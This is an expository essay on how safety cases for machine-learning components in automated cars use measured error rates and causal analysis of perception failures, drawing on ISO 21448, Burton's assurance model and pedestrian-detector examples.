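# Knowing Why Machine-Learning Components Fail: Causal Evidence in Safety Cases

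## Where errors come from and what a safety case must show

Cars, trains and industrial robots increasingly contain machine-learning components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules a programmer wrote. To build the pedestrian detector in an automated car, for example, developers take many camera images in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians, and adjust a neural network until it produces much the same boxes. Every such component makes mistakes, and before the car goes on sale its manufacturer has to argue that those mistakes will not cause unacceptable harm. Engineers call this argument and its evidence a safety case, and they disagree about how far it has to explain why the mistakes happen.

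### One missed pedestrian

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman steps off the kerb on a rainy evening with her umbrella tilted so that it hides her head and shoulders from an approaching automated car. The car's detection network was trained on few images of people under umbrellas and came to depend heavily on the outline of a head above shoulders. It does not detect her, so the planning software receives a list of objects that omits her. No other sensor makes up for the omission, and the car does not brake in time.

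Engineers had a vocabulary for such sequences long before cars used neural networks. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which means somebody has to judge what the cause was. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. Many errors never cause a failure, because a redundant part catches them, or because the system overwrites the wrong value or never uses it. If the detector misses the woman in one frame and finds her a tenth of a second later, the car probably brakes just the same.

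The chain repeats at every level of a system, since the failure of a component is a fault in whatever contains it. Missing the woman is therefore both a failure of the detector and a fault in the car, which can cause confusion. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) assigns each term to one level. An error is a wrong output of the trained model, and a failure occurs when later processing does not compensate for the error and an unsafe action can follow. Here the error is a false negative, meaning that the detector missed an object that was present, and the failure is the car driving on.

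Nothing in the detector had broken, so "fault" is an awkward word for what was wrong with it. The older road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions and assumes that a system working as intended is safe. A companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), addresses the remaining gap. It defines a functional insufficiency as either a specification, possibly incomplete, or a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of the driving scenario that starts the unwanted reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The weak classifier is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a car is the triggering condition.

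The woman's case has the same two parts. The detector had a lasting weakness with people whose upper outline is hidden, and a tilted umbrella turned that weakness into an error. The umbrella may not have been enough by itself. ISO allows for several conditions that build up gradually, so dusk and rain could also have been part of the trigger. Burton adds an earlier step, the cause of the insufficiency, which here was the shortage of umbrellas in the training images.

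### Where an error can start

That shortage is only one possible beginning. An error can originate at any point in the making or use of the component:

| Origin | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Specification | The requirement reads "detect pedestrians", and nobody decided whether a person on a scooter counts. |
| Data collection | The recording cars drove mostly in dry weather, so few images contain umbrellas. |
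| Labels | Annotators drew no box around people more than half hidden by parked cars. |
| Choice of model | The network shrinks every image first, which leaves a distant child only a few pixels tall. |
| Training | The developers tuned the network to avoid false alarms and accepted more misses in return. |
| Sensors | The curve of the windscreen blurs the edges of the camera's picture. |
| Changed surroundings | Two years after release, electric scooters fill the streets. |

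The boundaries between these causes are not sharp. A specification that never mentions rain will probably lead to a data set with little rain in it, and an engineer could reasonably attribute the resulting error to either the specification or the data. Causes also combine, and Avižienis and colleagues observe that later examination often traces system failures to several coexisting faults.

All seven can produce the same false negative but need very different remedies, which matters for safety. More pictures of umbrellas will help if the data had too few. They will not fix a problem with the windscreen, and they may make matters worse if the annotators keep leaving out half-hidden people. A count of missed pedestrians does not distinguish between these situations.

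### Chance, missing knowledge and missing ideas

Safety engineers also sort their uncertainty about errors by what could reduce it. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a paper they first presented in 2020, distinguish three kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process that a model describes. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that the engineers are aware of, such as an error rate that they have estimated from too few images. Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of something relevant: the factor is absent from the model because it occurred to nobody. (Any example of it spoils itself, since writing the factor down moves it into the epistemic class.)

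Their worked example is a camera that classifies objects as cars or pedestrians. The engineers assume that 60% of the objects it meets will be cars, 30% pedestrians and 10% something else. These shares express aleatoric uncertainty, because nobody can predict which object the camera will meet next. For an actual pedestrian, the engineers put the probability of a correct classification at 0.9, of the answer "car" at 0.005 and of no detection at 0.045. They assign the remaining 0.05 to "car or pedestrian", which the classifier cannot output, because they do not know how to divide it between the two answers. The true probability of a correct classification therefore lies between 0.90 and 0.95, and further observation would narrow the range. The 10% for "something else" is their allowance for ontological uncertainty. More images of cars and pedestrians will not reduce it; the engineers would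 have to study the roads again and extend the model to cover what they find.

How much is due to chance depends on the model used. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a pedestrian's unpredictable appearance in the lane as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which it defines as uncertainty that no further knowledge or data can reduce. Gansch and Adee more carefully call such uncertainty irreducible only for a given choice of model. For example, two orbiting planets follow Newton's equations exactly, with no randomness, but an observer who only records their positions can describe them with a table of frequencies. Similarly, a model of pedestrians that included school hours and bus stops would make some of their appearances predictable. When a safety case attributes a class of misses to chance, it is fair to ask whether somebody stopped looking for a cause.

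Ontological uncertainty is the hardest of the three to deal with. Redundant sensors offer limited protection against it, because designers can only protect against what they know about. Gansch and Adee expect observing the system in use after release to help more. They also argue that nobody can entirely rule out ontological uncertainty for a vehicle on open roads, so the safety case should show how the developers addressed it.

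### What a safety case claims

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For automated vehicles, that environment is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, for example city streets below 50 km/h without snow. The safety case must also define "acceptably safe". ISO calls this definition the acceptance criterion and gives the example of a tolerable rate of one accident per a given number of kilometres, which a manufacturer might derive from traffic statistics.

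For the component itself, Burton writes the requirement as a contract: whenever an input satisfies certain assumptions A, the output must satisfy certain guarantees G. Arriving at usable guarantees is already laborious. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" has to become a statement of what makes something a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden the detector must still find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Nobody can then check the contract for every possible image, so Burton replaces certainty with a probability:

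P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, a number close to one, and the probability is taken over the inputs the car will meet in its operational design domain.

The difficulty is in the words "will meet", because the manufacturer makes the case before release, about evenings that have not happened yet. Burton points out that for something as complex as automated driving, nobody can fully describe the distribution of future inputs. Test results describe images that already exist, so applying them to next winter requires the premise that next winter will resemble the test in the respects that matter for errors. A random sample from the right streets and seasons can justify this premise without anyone knowing what those respects are, provided that the streets, the detector and the rest of the car stay the same. If the manufacturer extends the service to a rainier city, a supplier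 retrains the network, or a cheaper model of the car lacks the radar that used to catch what the detector missed, the old figure still correctly describes the old test, but whether it applies to the new situation depends on what was causing the errors.

Burton acknowledges that a "leap of faith" remains between evidence and conclusion, and sees the task as choosing evidence that keeps the leap small. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still find gaps between what such arguments achieve and the level of integrity engineers reach in conventional safety-critical systems. They look for the source of those gaps in the causes of uncertainty in the arguments.

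### Three levels of question

"What produces this error?" can mean several things. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose theory of causation most of this work draws on, sorts such questions into three levels. Put to the pedestrian detector, they might run as follows:

- Association: in the recorded test drives, did the detector miss a larger share of people in rain than in dry weather?
- Intervention: if someone could make it rain, at hours chosen without regard to season or forecast, would the detector miss more people than if they kept it dry?
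- Counterfactual: the detector missed this woman on this wet evening. Would it have found her if the evening had been dry?

Counting misses shows whether they are associated with rain. That is useful for prediction as long as conditions hold, but it doesn't explain why misses and rain go together. If rain in the test city falls mostly in winter, when it is dark by five o'clock, then the wet recordings are also the dark ones, and darkness alone may cause the extra misses. In that case, spending money on a better wiper would not reduce them.

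The question about making it rain removes that ambiguity, and Pearl's notation for it is do(X = x). *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) explains the operation as a change to a model in which each quantity is a function of its direct causes. The analyst deletes the function that normally determines X, replaces X with the value x in the other functions, and changes nothing else. For the detector, do(rain = yes) cuts the link from season to rain, so dark evenings remain as common as before. The links that lead out of rain remain, so people still put up umbrellas, and an engineer who wants to isolate the effect of water on the lens has to hold umbrella use fixed too. The probability of a miss given do(rain = yes) may therefore differ considerably from the probability of a miss among recordings in which it rained.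 Koopmann and colleagues note that traditional probability theory cannot represent this difference. An analyst has to estimate it through an experiment or through assumptions about what influences what.

A counterfactual concerns one event and changes one thing about it while keeping the rest the same, including the pedestrian's coat, her distance from the car and the light. Nobody can rerun the evening, so the answer always depends on a model of how the error came about. Knowing the general effect of rain is not enough, because rain may raise the rate of misses across the city and still have made no difference in her case, if she would have carried the umbrella open against the wind on a dry evening too. Koopmann and colleagues remark that people habitually reason this way after a traffic accident and learn from it how to avoid the next one.

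### A prerequisite or an aid

The strong claim about causal knowledge is that an adequate safety case is impossible without knowing what causes errors. The weaker claim is that this knowledge makes a safety case stronger or cheaper to produce.

Koopmann and colleagues come close to the strong version. They call an understanding of the causalities behind critical traffic scenarios a "prerequisite" for developing and safeguarding automated driving, and support the claim by comparing two safety rules. The first requires the car to stay at least five metres from other road users at all times. This lowers the measured danger on average, but it doesn't help a car that swerves on an empty icy road, and it makes the car keep a pointless distance from parked vehicles. It also doesn't justify a claim that the car copes with slippery roads. The second rule is based on the knowledge that rain and frost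 together make ice, which reduces grip. It keeps the car from operating when precipitation reaches 10 mm an hour at or below 0 °C. The manufacturer can therefore state in the safety case that this rule addresses an identified danger.

The comparison is persuasive within its scope, but the causes it considers are traffic conditions, such as ice, rather than errors of a neural network. Applying its conclusion to the inside of a learned component needs a separate argument. The comparison also shows that one rule has a better foundation than another, as the weak version predicts. Establishing the strong version would require showing that a safety case without the causal rule could never be good enough.

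Burton mostly argues for something nearer the weak version. The estimated failure rate stays at the centre of the safety case, and understanding the causes, types and distribution of errors increases confidence in that estimate. Some passages contain a stronger claim, that the statistical argument is valid only if we understand how insufficiencies propagate into failures. The literature is evidently divided between the two versions, and sometimes both appear in a single paper.

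The strong version also can't require engineers to know every cause. If Gansch and Adee are right that ontological uncertainty never disappears on open roads, that requirement would permanently rule out every automated car. Defenders of the strong version have to say which causes engineers must know, and how well. A single adequate safety case based only on measured error rates would then refute them. The weak version is harder to refute, but it could also be false. Causal analysis takes skilled people and money, and it might barely change either the confidence in the case or the amount of testing.

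## Performance tests: what a measured error rate supports

The simplest alternative to explaining errors is to count them. A developer runs the pedestrian detector on a large collection of images, compares its boxes with the ones people drew, and reports the share of pedestrians it missed. Using this miss rate to support the claim of a safety case requires several assumptions.

### From a probability to a count

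Burton writes the acceptance condition as a weighted sum. If P(i) is the probability that the car meets input i in its operational design domain, the detector is acceptably safe when

(sum of P(i) over all inputs where A and G hold) / (sum of P(i) over all inputs where A holds) ≥ AC

Common inputs affect the overall success rate more than rare ones. Suppose nine in ten inputs are dry, and the detector meets its guarantees on 99.9% of dry inputs and 99% of wet ones. Its overall probability of meeting them is then 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.9981, which satisfies an acceptance criterion of, say, 0.997.

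Nobody can calculate this sum for real streets, because P is unknown and there are far too many inputs. Burton therefore lets a measured failure rate stand in for it:

λ = (number of test inputs where A holds and G fails) / (number of test inputs where A holds)

The developer checks that 1 − λ exceeds AC. This check gives every test image equal weight, which, as Burton notes, amounts to assuming that all inputs are equally likely. If the developer tests the same detector on equal numbers of dry and wet images, the result is 0.9945 and the detector fails. The opposite mistake, passing a detector that will fall short in use, is more dangerous. If the developer tests on the usual mix, measures 0.9981 and then sells the car in a city where 40% of inputs are wet, the same detector will score 0.9954 in use, below the criterion.

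Drawing the test inputs in the proportions the car will meet solves this problem, because each kind of input then has the right weight in the result. The inputs also have to be separate trials. A camera that films one woman for two seconds at 30 frames a second produces 60 images of her, but they contain hardly more information about the detector's reliability than a handful would. Someone has to judge correctly whether each output met the guarantee, or correct the measured recall for mistakes in the labels. Finally, A has to hold on the road as well as in the test, and Burton requires a separate argument that it does.

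Developers often have good reasons to test on an unrepresentative mix. To find weaknesses, they choose images with umbrellas, tunnels and low sun, because another thousand images of a dry afternoon will probably reveal nothing new. Burton wants test inputs to represent the domain and to be capable of revealing failures, and recommends covering each class of similar inputs as well as edge cases. These aims conflict, because a test set full of edge cases reveals more errors but gives no usable error rate unless the developer knows how common each case is and weights the results accordingly.

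Even a correct average error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed, which can matter for safety. Suppose the detector examines ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. If the misses are scattered, the car fails to detect her for a tenth of a second at a time, but if they come in runs of ten, it fails to detect her for a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. Burton's guarantees therefore limit successive misses, and can also require similar error rates across classes of input.

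### How far a car must drive

The lower the tolerable failure rate, the more precisely the developer has to estimate it, and for rare events this takes a great deal of data. Suppose the acceptance criterion for a whole car is a mean distance of at least 3.85 million km between collisions. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is exp(−d/m), where m is the true mean distance. The manufacturer needs a test so long that a car no better than the limit would very probably have a collision before the end. Allowing such a car a 5% chance of getting through gives

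exp(−d / 3.85 million) = 0.05

d = −ln(0.05) × 3.85 million ≈ 3.0 × 3.85 million ≈ 11.5 million km

The factor of about three applies to any rate. For example, supporting a requirement of at most one miss in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss.

Engineers say that a successful test of this length supports the claim "with 95% confidence". This means that a car exactly at the limit would pass only one such test in twenty, not that the car has a 95% probability of being good enough.

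A hundred test cars that each covered 100,000 km a year would need about fourteen months to drive 11.5 million km. One collision during the test would raise the required distance to about 18 million km. Even a car three times better than the criterion would have a 63% chance of at least one collision within 11.5 million km.

Most car parts don't need anything like this. RAND, an American research institute, explains why in a report on how much driving it takes to demonstrate a failure rate. Typical components are much simpler, and engineers can define their operating conditions and recreate them in a laboratory. For example, they test a curtain airbag by measuring its inflation time and fill capacity over a range of temperatures and impacts. Nobody can list the conditions of a city street in the same way. Early road tests were also too short to measure a failure rate precisely. RAND cites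 Google's test fleet, which drove 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes. Even if those crashes were independent and the rate constant, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 crashes per million miles.

The demands on airliners are far beyond the reach of such tests. To support a bound of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, the factor of three calls for three billion hours without an accident, or some 340,000 years of flight. Lorenzo Strigini, who published this argument with Bev Littlewood in 1993, restated it in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They framed the problem as one of Bayesian inference, in which the value of evidence depends on how far it improves on the probabilities people assigned beforehand. The limited flying before certification improves them very little when the claimed accident rate is so low, so any confidence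 in the claim must come mostly from prior knowledge. (Another participant in the discussion had "lots of issues" with applying Poisson models, the family to which the constant-rate formula belongs, to software failures at all.)

Redundant sensors can reduce the test distance needed if they rarely fail together. Even then, the distance is long enough that safety engineers look for evidence besides test driving.

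### What an update does to the count

The formula contains a single m, so it assumes that the car doesn't change during the test. Suppose that after 10 million km without a collision, the developers retrain the detector on more images of umbrellas. Retraining can change any of the network's weights, and so change its output on images that have nothing to do with umbrellas. The car drove the 10 million km with the old detector, so they don't prove that the new one is better everywhere, though it may well be.

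Training meant to make a network more robust can also make it less accurate. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, trained two versions of a detector for five kinds of traffic sign on a small ground robot. They trained one version normally and the other, to make it more robust, with images altered slightly to mislead the network. This technique had lowered the estimated misclassification rate in several of their other experiments, but on the robot it reduced the detector's mean average precision, a common score for detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can make the detector less reliable overall.

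Strictly, then, the count should restart at zero after every update, and a manufacturer that updates its cars every few months would never complete the test. It could instead partly count the kilometres driven before the update. To do so, it needs a causal argument that the update cannot have made matters worse in certain respects, for example that new route-planning software does not change the detector's input or output.

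Running the new detector on the old recordings is useful even without such an argument, because it shows directly whether the new version misses people the old one found. This doesn't establish whether the car would have avoided a collision. If the new detector had made the car brake earlier, the later images would have been different, and the pedestrian might have behaved differently too.

### Splitting the average by situation

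A single error rate also doesn't show how performance differs between conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each situation, such as rain at night, and combining the records according to how often each situation occurs. When it is uncertain which situation applied, an observation can be split between records. For example, if the probability of rain was 80%, a miss adds 0.8 to the rainy record and 0.2 to the dry one.

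They tried the method on YOLOv12, a recent object detector, which they trained on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. Each person the annotators marked in the validation images counts as one trial.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
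| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.227 |

The detector missed a third of all people, but as Herd and colleagues acknowledge, this count gives a distant figure half hidden behind other objects the same weight as someone directly in front of the car. Comparing the rows is more informative. The overall recall is based on 24,650 instances, so its statistical error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way if the instances are independent. That precision does not apply to the recall for people crossing the road in fog at dawn, where the detector found 5 out of 22.

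The 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 10% to 43%. It is wide because the sample is small, but it lies entirely below the overall figure of 65%. The calculation treats the 22 people as independent trials, but several of them may stand in the same foggy image, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

Herd and colleagues report 0.25 for this situation rather than 0.227 because their method in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every count. This addition is negligible with thousands of observations but prevents hasty conclusions when there are few. For example, the test images contain only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Plain division gives a recall of zero, whereas their method gives one third and marks the estimate as highly uncertain.

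Fog at dawn or dusk accounts for fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the data, so it barely affects the overall recall. In another place it could. As an illustration only, suppose that situation supplied 20% of the people the car meets, while recall in that fog and outside it stayed the same. Overall recall would fall from 0.65 to about 0.57:

0.2 × 0.227 + 0.8 × 0.654 ≈ 0.57

With the two ends of the interval in place of 0.227, the result ranges from 0.54 to 0.61.

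Splitting the results by condition lets a manufacturer recalculate the overall rate for a new mix of conditions without knowing why fog is difficult. This assumes that the rate within each condition stays constant, but the fog on a coastal road may be thicker than the fog in the test images. The separate estimates also depend on correct weather labels. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into the foggy group, the estimated recall for that group rose towards the clear-day level.

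The table also doesn't show what caused the misses, because several explanations are compatible with 5 out of 22. Fog lowers contrast, and that alone may account for them. But the training images may also have contained little fog, or the people out at that hour may have worn dark coats and stood further from the camera. The annotators might even have drawn boxes around shapes that were not people.

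Splitting the data further, by clothing and distance for instance, would narrow the possibilities, but would soon leave too few people in each group. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations. Spread evenly, the 24,650 people would come to about 24 per situation, hardly more than the foggy row has now. A condition that nobody thought of has no row, which is the ontological uncertainty described in the previous section.

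Engineers can still act if they know where errors are concentrated. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting use of the system in fog at dawn or dusk, or collecting more data in those conditions first. The restriction protects people whichever explanation is right, but it makes the car less useful and doesn't show how to improve it.

### The best case for counting

A defender of statistical evidence can concede most of these difficulties and answer that better statistics will deal with them. Dong and colleagues start from the probability that the next input, drawn according to expected use, is misclassified. Software engineers call a description of expected use an operational profile. If the developer divides the possible inputs into m small cells, the probability becomes

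λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets it wrong there. The weights missing from a plain count are back. To estimate each λᵢ, Dong and colleagues test the classifier on many inputs from within the cell, so they aren't limited to the original test data.

Dong and colleagues' simplest example is a classifier for points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. The average error rate over all cells was 0.30%, but the rate weighted by expected use was 0.49%, because the errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were common. The error rate on an ordinary test set was 1.8%. They attribute the low average over the cells to the classifier's robustness. Their labelling rule may also have lowered it, because in a cell without data they take the classifier's majority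 answer as correct, so a cell in which it is consistently wrong counts as free of errors. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if such cells exist.

For images, which have too many pixels for anyone to examine every cell, they estimate expected use from compressed versions of the data and test a random sample of cells. They state seven assumptions, including that the data represent expected use and that the estimates for different cells are independent. They concede that the independence is hard to justify in practice. Critics can challenge the stated assumptions, but none of them concerns why a cell is difficult.

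It is hard to learn the profile of expected use before anyone has used the system. Developers can do so through shadow operation, in which the component processes real sensor data in cars on the road but has no influence on the driving. A thousand customers' cars that each cover 15,000 km a year would supply 15 million km annually, in whatever weather the customers drive. A new version could go through the same process before it controls anything.

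In shadow operation, the detector's output doesn't show the pedestrians it missed, so another sensor or a human annotator has to find them. Because the component isn't driving, the developer can count its errors but has to estimate separately how many would have led to collisions. Herd and colleagues designed their accounts with shadow operation in mind, but so far they have tested them only on a 5,000-cycle simulation and the fixed BDD100K images. In the simulation, the method recovered the failure rates they had set.

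The most impressive counts come from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash rates beside benchmarks for human drivers. For crashes in which an airbag went off in its own vehicle, it reports a rate of 0.05 per million miles, against a benchmark of 1.12. Over 100 million miles, those rates would amount to about 5 such crashes instead of 112, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance. The figures for single cities need more caution. The rate for Los Angeles is 0.00, which by the factor of three means only that the true rate is probably below three divided by the miles driven there.

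The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's record, after roughly 100 million miles without a human driver, to a clinical trial stopped early because the treatment is plainly working. Schneier quotes the comparison in *AI vs. Human Drivers* and remarks that the article reads as if Waymo had paid for it. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) calls Slotkin's position compelling, but only as a starting point for examining the evidence more closely. One reason for caution is that severe events are rarer than airbag deployments. If the tolerable rate is one death per 100 million miles, the test would need about 300 million miles without a death. A company will almost certainly update its software while driving that far. Its record is then valuable evidence that it has been good at producing safe versions, but weaker evidence that the next version will be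 safe.

### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London compares machine learning with medicine more carefully than Slotkin does. In 2019 he argued against a blanket requirement that machine-learning systems in medicine be explainable, on the ground that medicine itself often cannot meet it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the relevant causes fairly completely, and London thinks it is a mistake to expect the same of medicine.

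He adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved the theory false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate, which many expected to protect them. More of them developed cancer than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. London concludes that careful testing of whether something works should come before any demand to explain how it works, and that preferring a less accurate system because people can understand it may lead to deaths.

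Applied to cars, the argument implies that we don't need to know why a detector misses some pedestrians if it misses fewer than any alternative. This challenges the view that a safety case needs causal knowledge.

One reply is that clinical trials are interventions. In a randomised trial, researchers choose by lot which patients receive a treatment, so the groups differ systematically only in the treatment. In Pearl's terms, they estimate the effect of do(treatment = yes). A doctor who relies on such a trial may not know how the drug works but does know that it causes the improvement. London himself says that randomised trials can establish causal relationships. An ordinary performance test doesn't establish what causes a detector's errors, because the tester changes nothing and only records how often the detector missed people in the available images. Waymo's comparison isn't a randomised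 trial either, since nobody assigned journeys by lot to driverless cars and human drivers. The difference in airbag crashes is so large that other differences between the journeys would have to be very large to account for it, but smaller advantages would be harder to interpret.

London also discusses what can go wrong without an intervention. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than the general population. Hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk. The prediction was correct as long as hospitals kept doing this, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go without intensive care would have taken away the care that made it correct.

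The reply does not refute London's argument. Medicine uses many drugs without knowing how they work in the body, so his examples still count against requiring an account of what happens inside the network. The acceptance condition also concerns a rate, not the effects that the reply addresses, and random sampling can measure that rate for a given detector on given streets without any intervention.

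The remaining cases are those in which the streets or the detector change. Medicine has a similar problem. Doctors often treat people who are older or sicker than the trial participants, and London grants that their judgements then go beyond the validated evidence. But doctors can rely on aspirin being the same substance in every tablet, whereas the detector in next spring's software may be a different network from the one that passed the test.

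## Engineering analysis: tracing errors from cause to hazard

When the streets or the detector change, a manufacturer needs some idea of what was causing the misses. Engineers traditionally look for causes by reasoning about a system before they have many failures to study, asking what could go wrong, what would follow and what would stop it. In 2022 Burton adapted this practice to machine-learning components, and a similar approach has since become part of an international specification for road vehicles.

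### Two ends of a chain

Burton's model follows the same chain as the case of the woman with the umbrella, from a gap in the training images to a car that drives on. He places a stage called post-processing between the missed detection and the unsafe action. This stage includes anything that checks or corrects the trained model's output before the car acts on it. It might, for example, compare the output with radar or reject an image unlike anything in the training data.

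Engineers can break this chain by removing the cause of the weakness or by catching the error before it does harm. To decide where to act, they can trace the chain in both directions.

Working forwards, the team starts from what might be wrong and asks what harm it could do. Burton borrows from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a conventional method in which a team lists the ways each part can fail and works out the consequences. For example, a brake hose can leak and make the pedal soft. For a neural network, the team lists insufficiencies instead of part failures. For each one, they record its possible causes, the errors it could lead to and the safety goal those errors would violate. They then judge how well the design suppresses the cause and how well checks in operation stop the remaining errors. They also note anything that would weaken these measures. If few pictures of people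 under umbrellas exist, a plan to collect more may not yield enough. If nobody can explain the network's outputs, the run-time checks and the causal analysis are both limited.

Engineers working backwards start from a failure found in testing and look for its causes. Suppose a test car brakes late for a child beside a parked van. The engineers might find that the detector missed her for half a second, and that the radar picked her up but the software dismissed the signal as a reflection from the van. Retraining the detector might then be the wrong remedy or only part of the right one.

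Burton thinks engineers need both forward and backward analysis in practice. Forward analysis can find a weakness before it hurts anyone, but only if somebody thinks of it. Backward analysis requires less imagination, but it can only start after something has gone wrong.

### Four categories of evidence

The analysis leaves the team with a list of suspected weaknesses and some proposed remedies. Burton sorts the evidence about them into four categories.

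The first is the measured failure rate. He expects it will usually not be enough by itself, because no feasible test can sample such complex operating conditions well.

The second category covers evaluations of specific insufficiencies in the trained model. Engineers can examine whether errors occur in runs and whether the model handles every relevant class of input. They can measure how much an image can change before the output becomes wrong. They can also look inside the network, for example with heat maps that mark the parts of an image that most influenced a wrong answer. Burton cautions that this last kind of evidence may not measure any property that leads to errors, though it can increase confidence in other findings.

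The third category consists of measures used during operation. Some extend the model to output an uncertainty estimate, while others check whether its outputs are plausible or repeat the task with a different algorithm or sensor. The category also includes measures outside the component, such as driving more slowly in bad weather. Engineers rate such a measure by its diagnostic coverage, the share of errors of a given class that it catches.

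Burton combines these categories in one inference. For every class of insufficiency or error k, the engineers show that

Eₖ ≥ VTₖ and OTₖ ≥ DCₖ

and infer from all of these results together that

1 − λ ≥ AC

Eₖ is a measurement of the model, and VTₖ is the validation target it has to reach. OTₖ is the diagnostic coverage achieved, and DCₖ is the coverage required. As before, λ is the component's failure rate and AC is the acceptance criterion. The conclusion does not follow deductively, since every target could be met while a class of error that nobody listed still causes failures. Burton marks this step as inductive, and it is where his "leap of faith" occurs.

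An invented example shows why he wants coverage argued separately for each class. Suppose radar catches 90% of the pedestrians the camera misses because of rain, but only 20% of those the camera misses because they are behind a parked car, which also blocks much of the radar signal.

| | Missed because of rain | Missed behind parked cars | All misses | Misses that radar doesn't catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
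| Wet city | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.12% |
| Dry city with crowded kerbs | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.33% |

The detector has the same miss rate in both cities, but the car overlooks nearly three times as many people in the second. To calculate this, engineers only need to sort the misses by circumstance and measure the coverage for each. They need causal knowledge to support the claim that the 90% coverage will hold in a third city. They might argue that drops on the camera lens do not affect the radar.

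The fourth category, design-time measures, covers changes engineers make when the other three leave the argument too weak. Engineers can narrow the conditions in which the car operates, choose a different type of model, set new criteria for the training data or adjust the network's architecture. These measures have no term of their own in the inference. New training images, for example, contribute to it only once tests show that the retrained model's figures have improved.

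### Reading the pedestrian table

Burton illustrates the forward analysis with a function that recognises pedestrians. It must correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, often enough and precisely enough to avoid a collision. He leaves N, the range and the required rates open because they depend on the application. His table then follows several classes of error back to a cause and on to a remedy. Three of its rows, turned on their side, look like this:

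| | False negative | False positive | Wrong classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | Lack of robustness | Lack of generalisation | Unreliable confidence values |
| Cause | Deep networks react to minor changes in the input | Distribution shift | Uncalibrated output scores |
| Design-time measure | Adversarial training | N/A | Temperature scaling |
| Metric | Robustness to adversarial and other perturbations | N/A | Remaining error rate and accuracy |
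| Operation-time measure | Robustness certificates | Out-of-distribution detection | N/A |
| Metric | Certifiable perturbation strength | Diagnostic coverage | N/A |

In a hypothetical false negative, the detector finds a man in one frame but misses him in the next because of slight sensor noise. The suspected cause is that deep networks are sensitive to small changes in their input. The proposed remedy is adversarial training, or training on slightly altered images, which made Dong and colleagues' robot detector less accurate. Developers measure its success by how much alteration the trained network tolerates.

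A robustness certificate can help while the car is driving. It mathematically guarantees that no change to the current image below a certain size would alter the network's output, and that size is the metric. But the output may still be wrong, and if the network misses a person in the current image, the certificate may guarantee that it would miss them in every similar image too. The certificate also doesn't cover larger changes, such as an umbrella over someone's head.

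The false positive in the second column comes from distribution shift, a difference between the training data and what the car encounters in use. For example, life-size advertisements of people might appear at bus stops after the car goes on sale, and the car might brake hard for them. Burton lists no design-time measure against this, nor a metric for one. Protection therefore depends entirely on out-of-distribution detection, a run-time check that flags inputs unlike the training data.

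The check needs high diagnostic coverage because nothing upstream has reduced the number of errors it must catch. Before release, developers can measure this coverage only with unfamiliar images they have thought of, although the check is meant to deal with the ones they haven't. They also have to decide what the car should do when the check raises an alarm. If the car discards the detector's output, it may ignore a real pedestrian in an unfamiliar scene, replacing a false positive with a false negative. Slowing down would be safer, but the planning software and the traffic behind would then have to cope with a car that slows for no visible reason.

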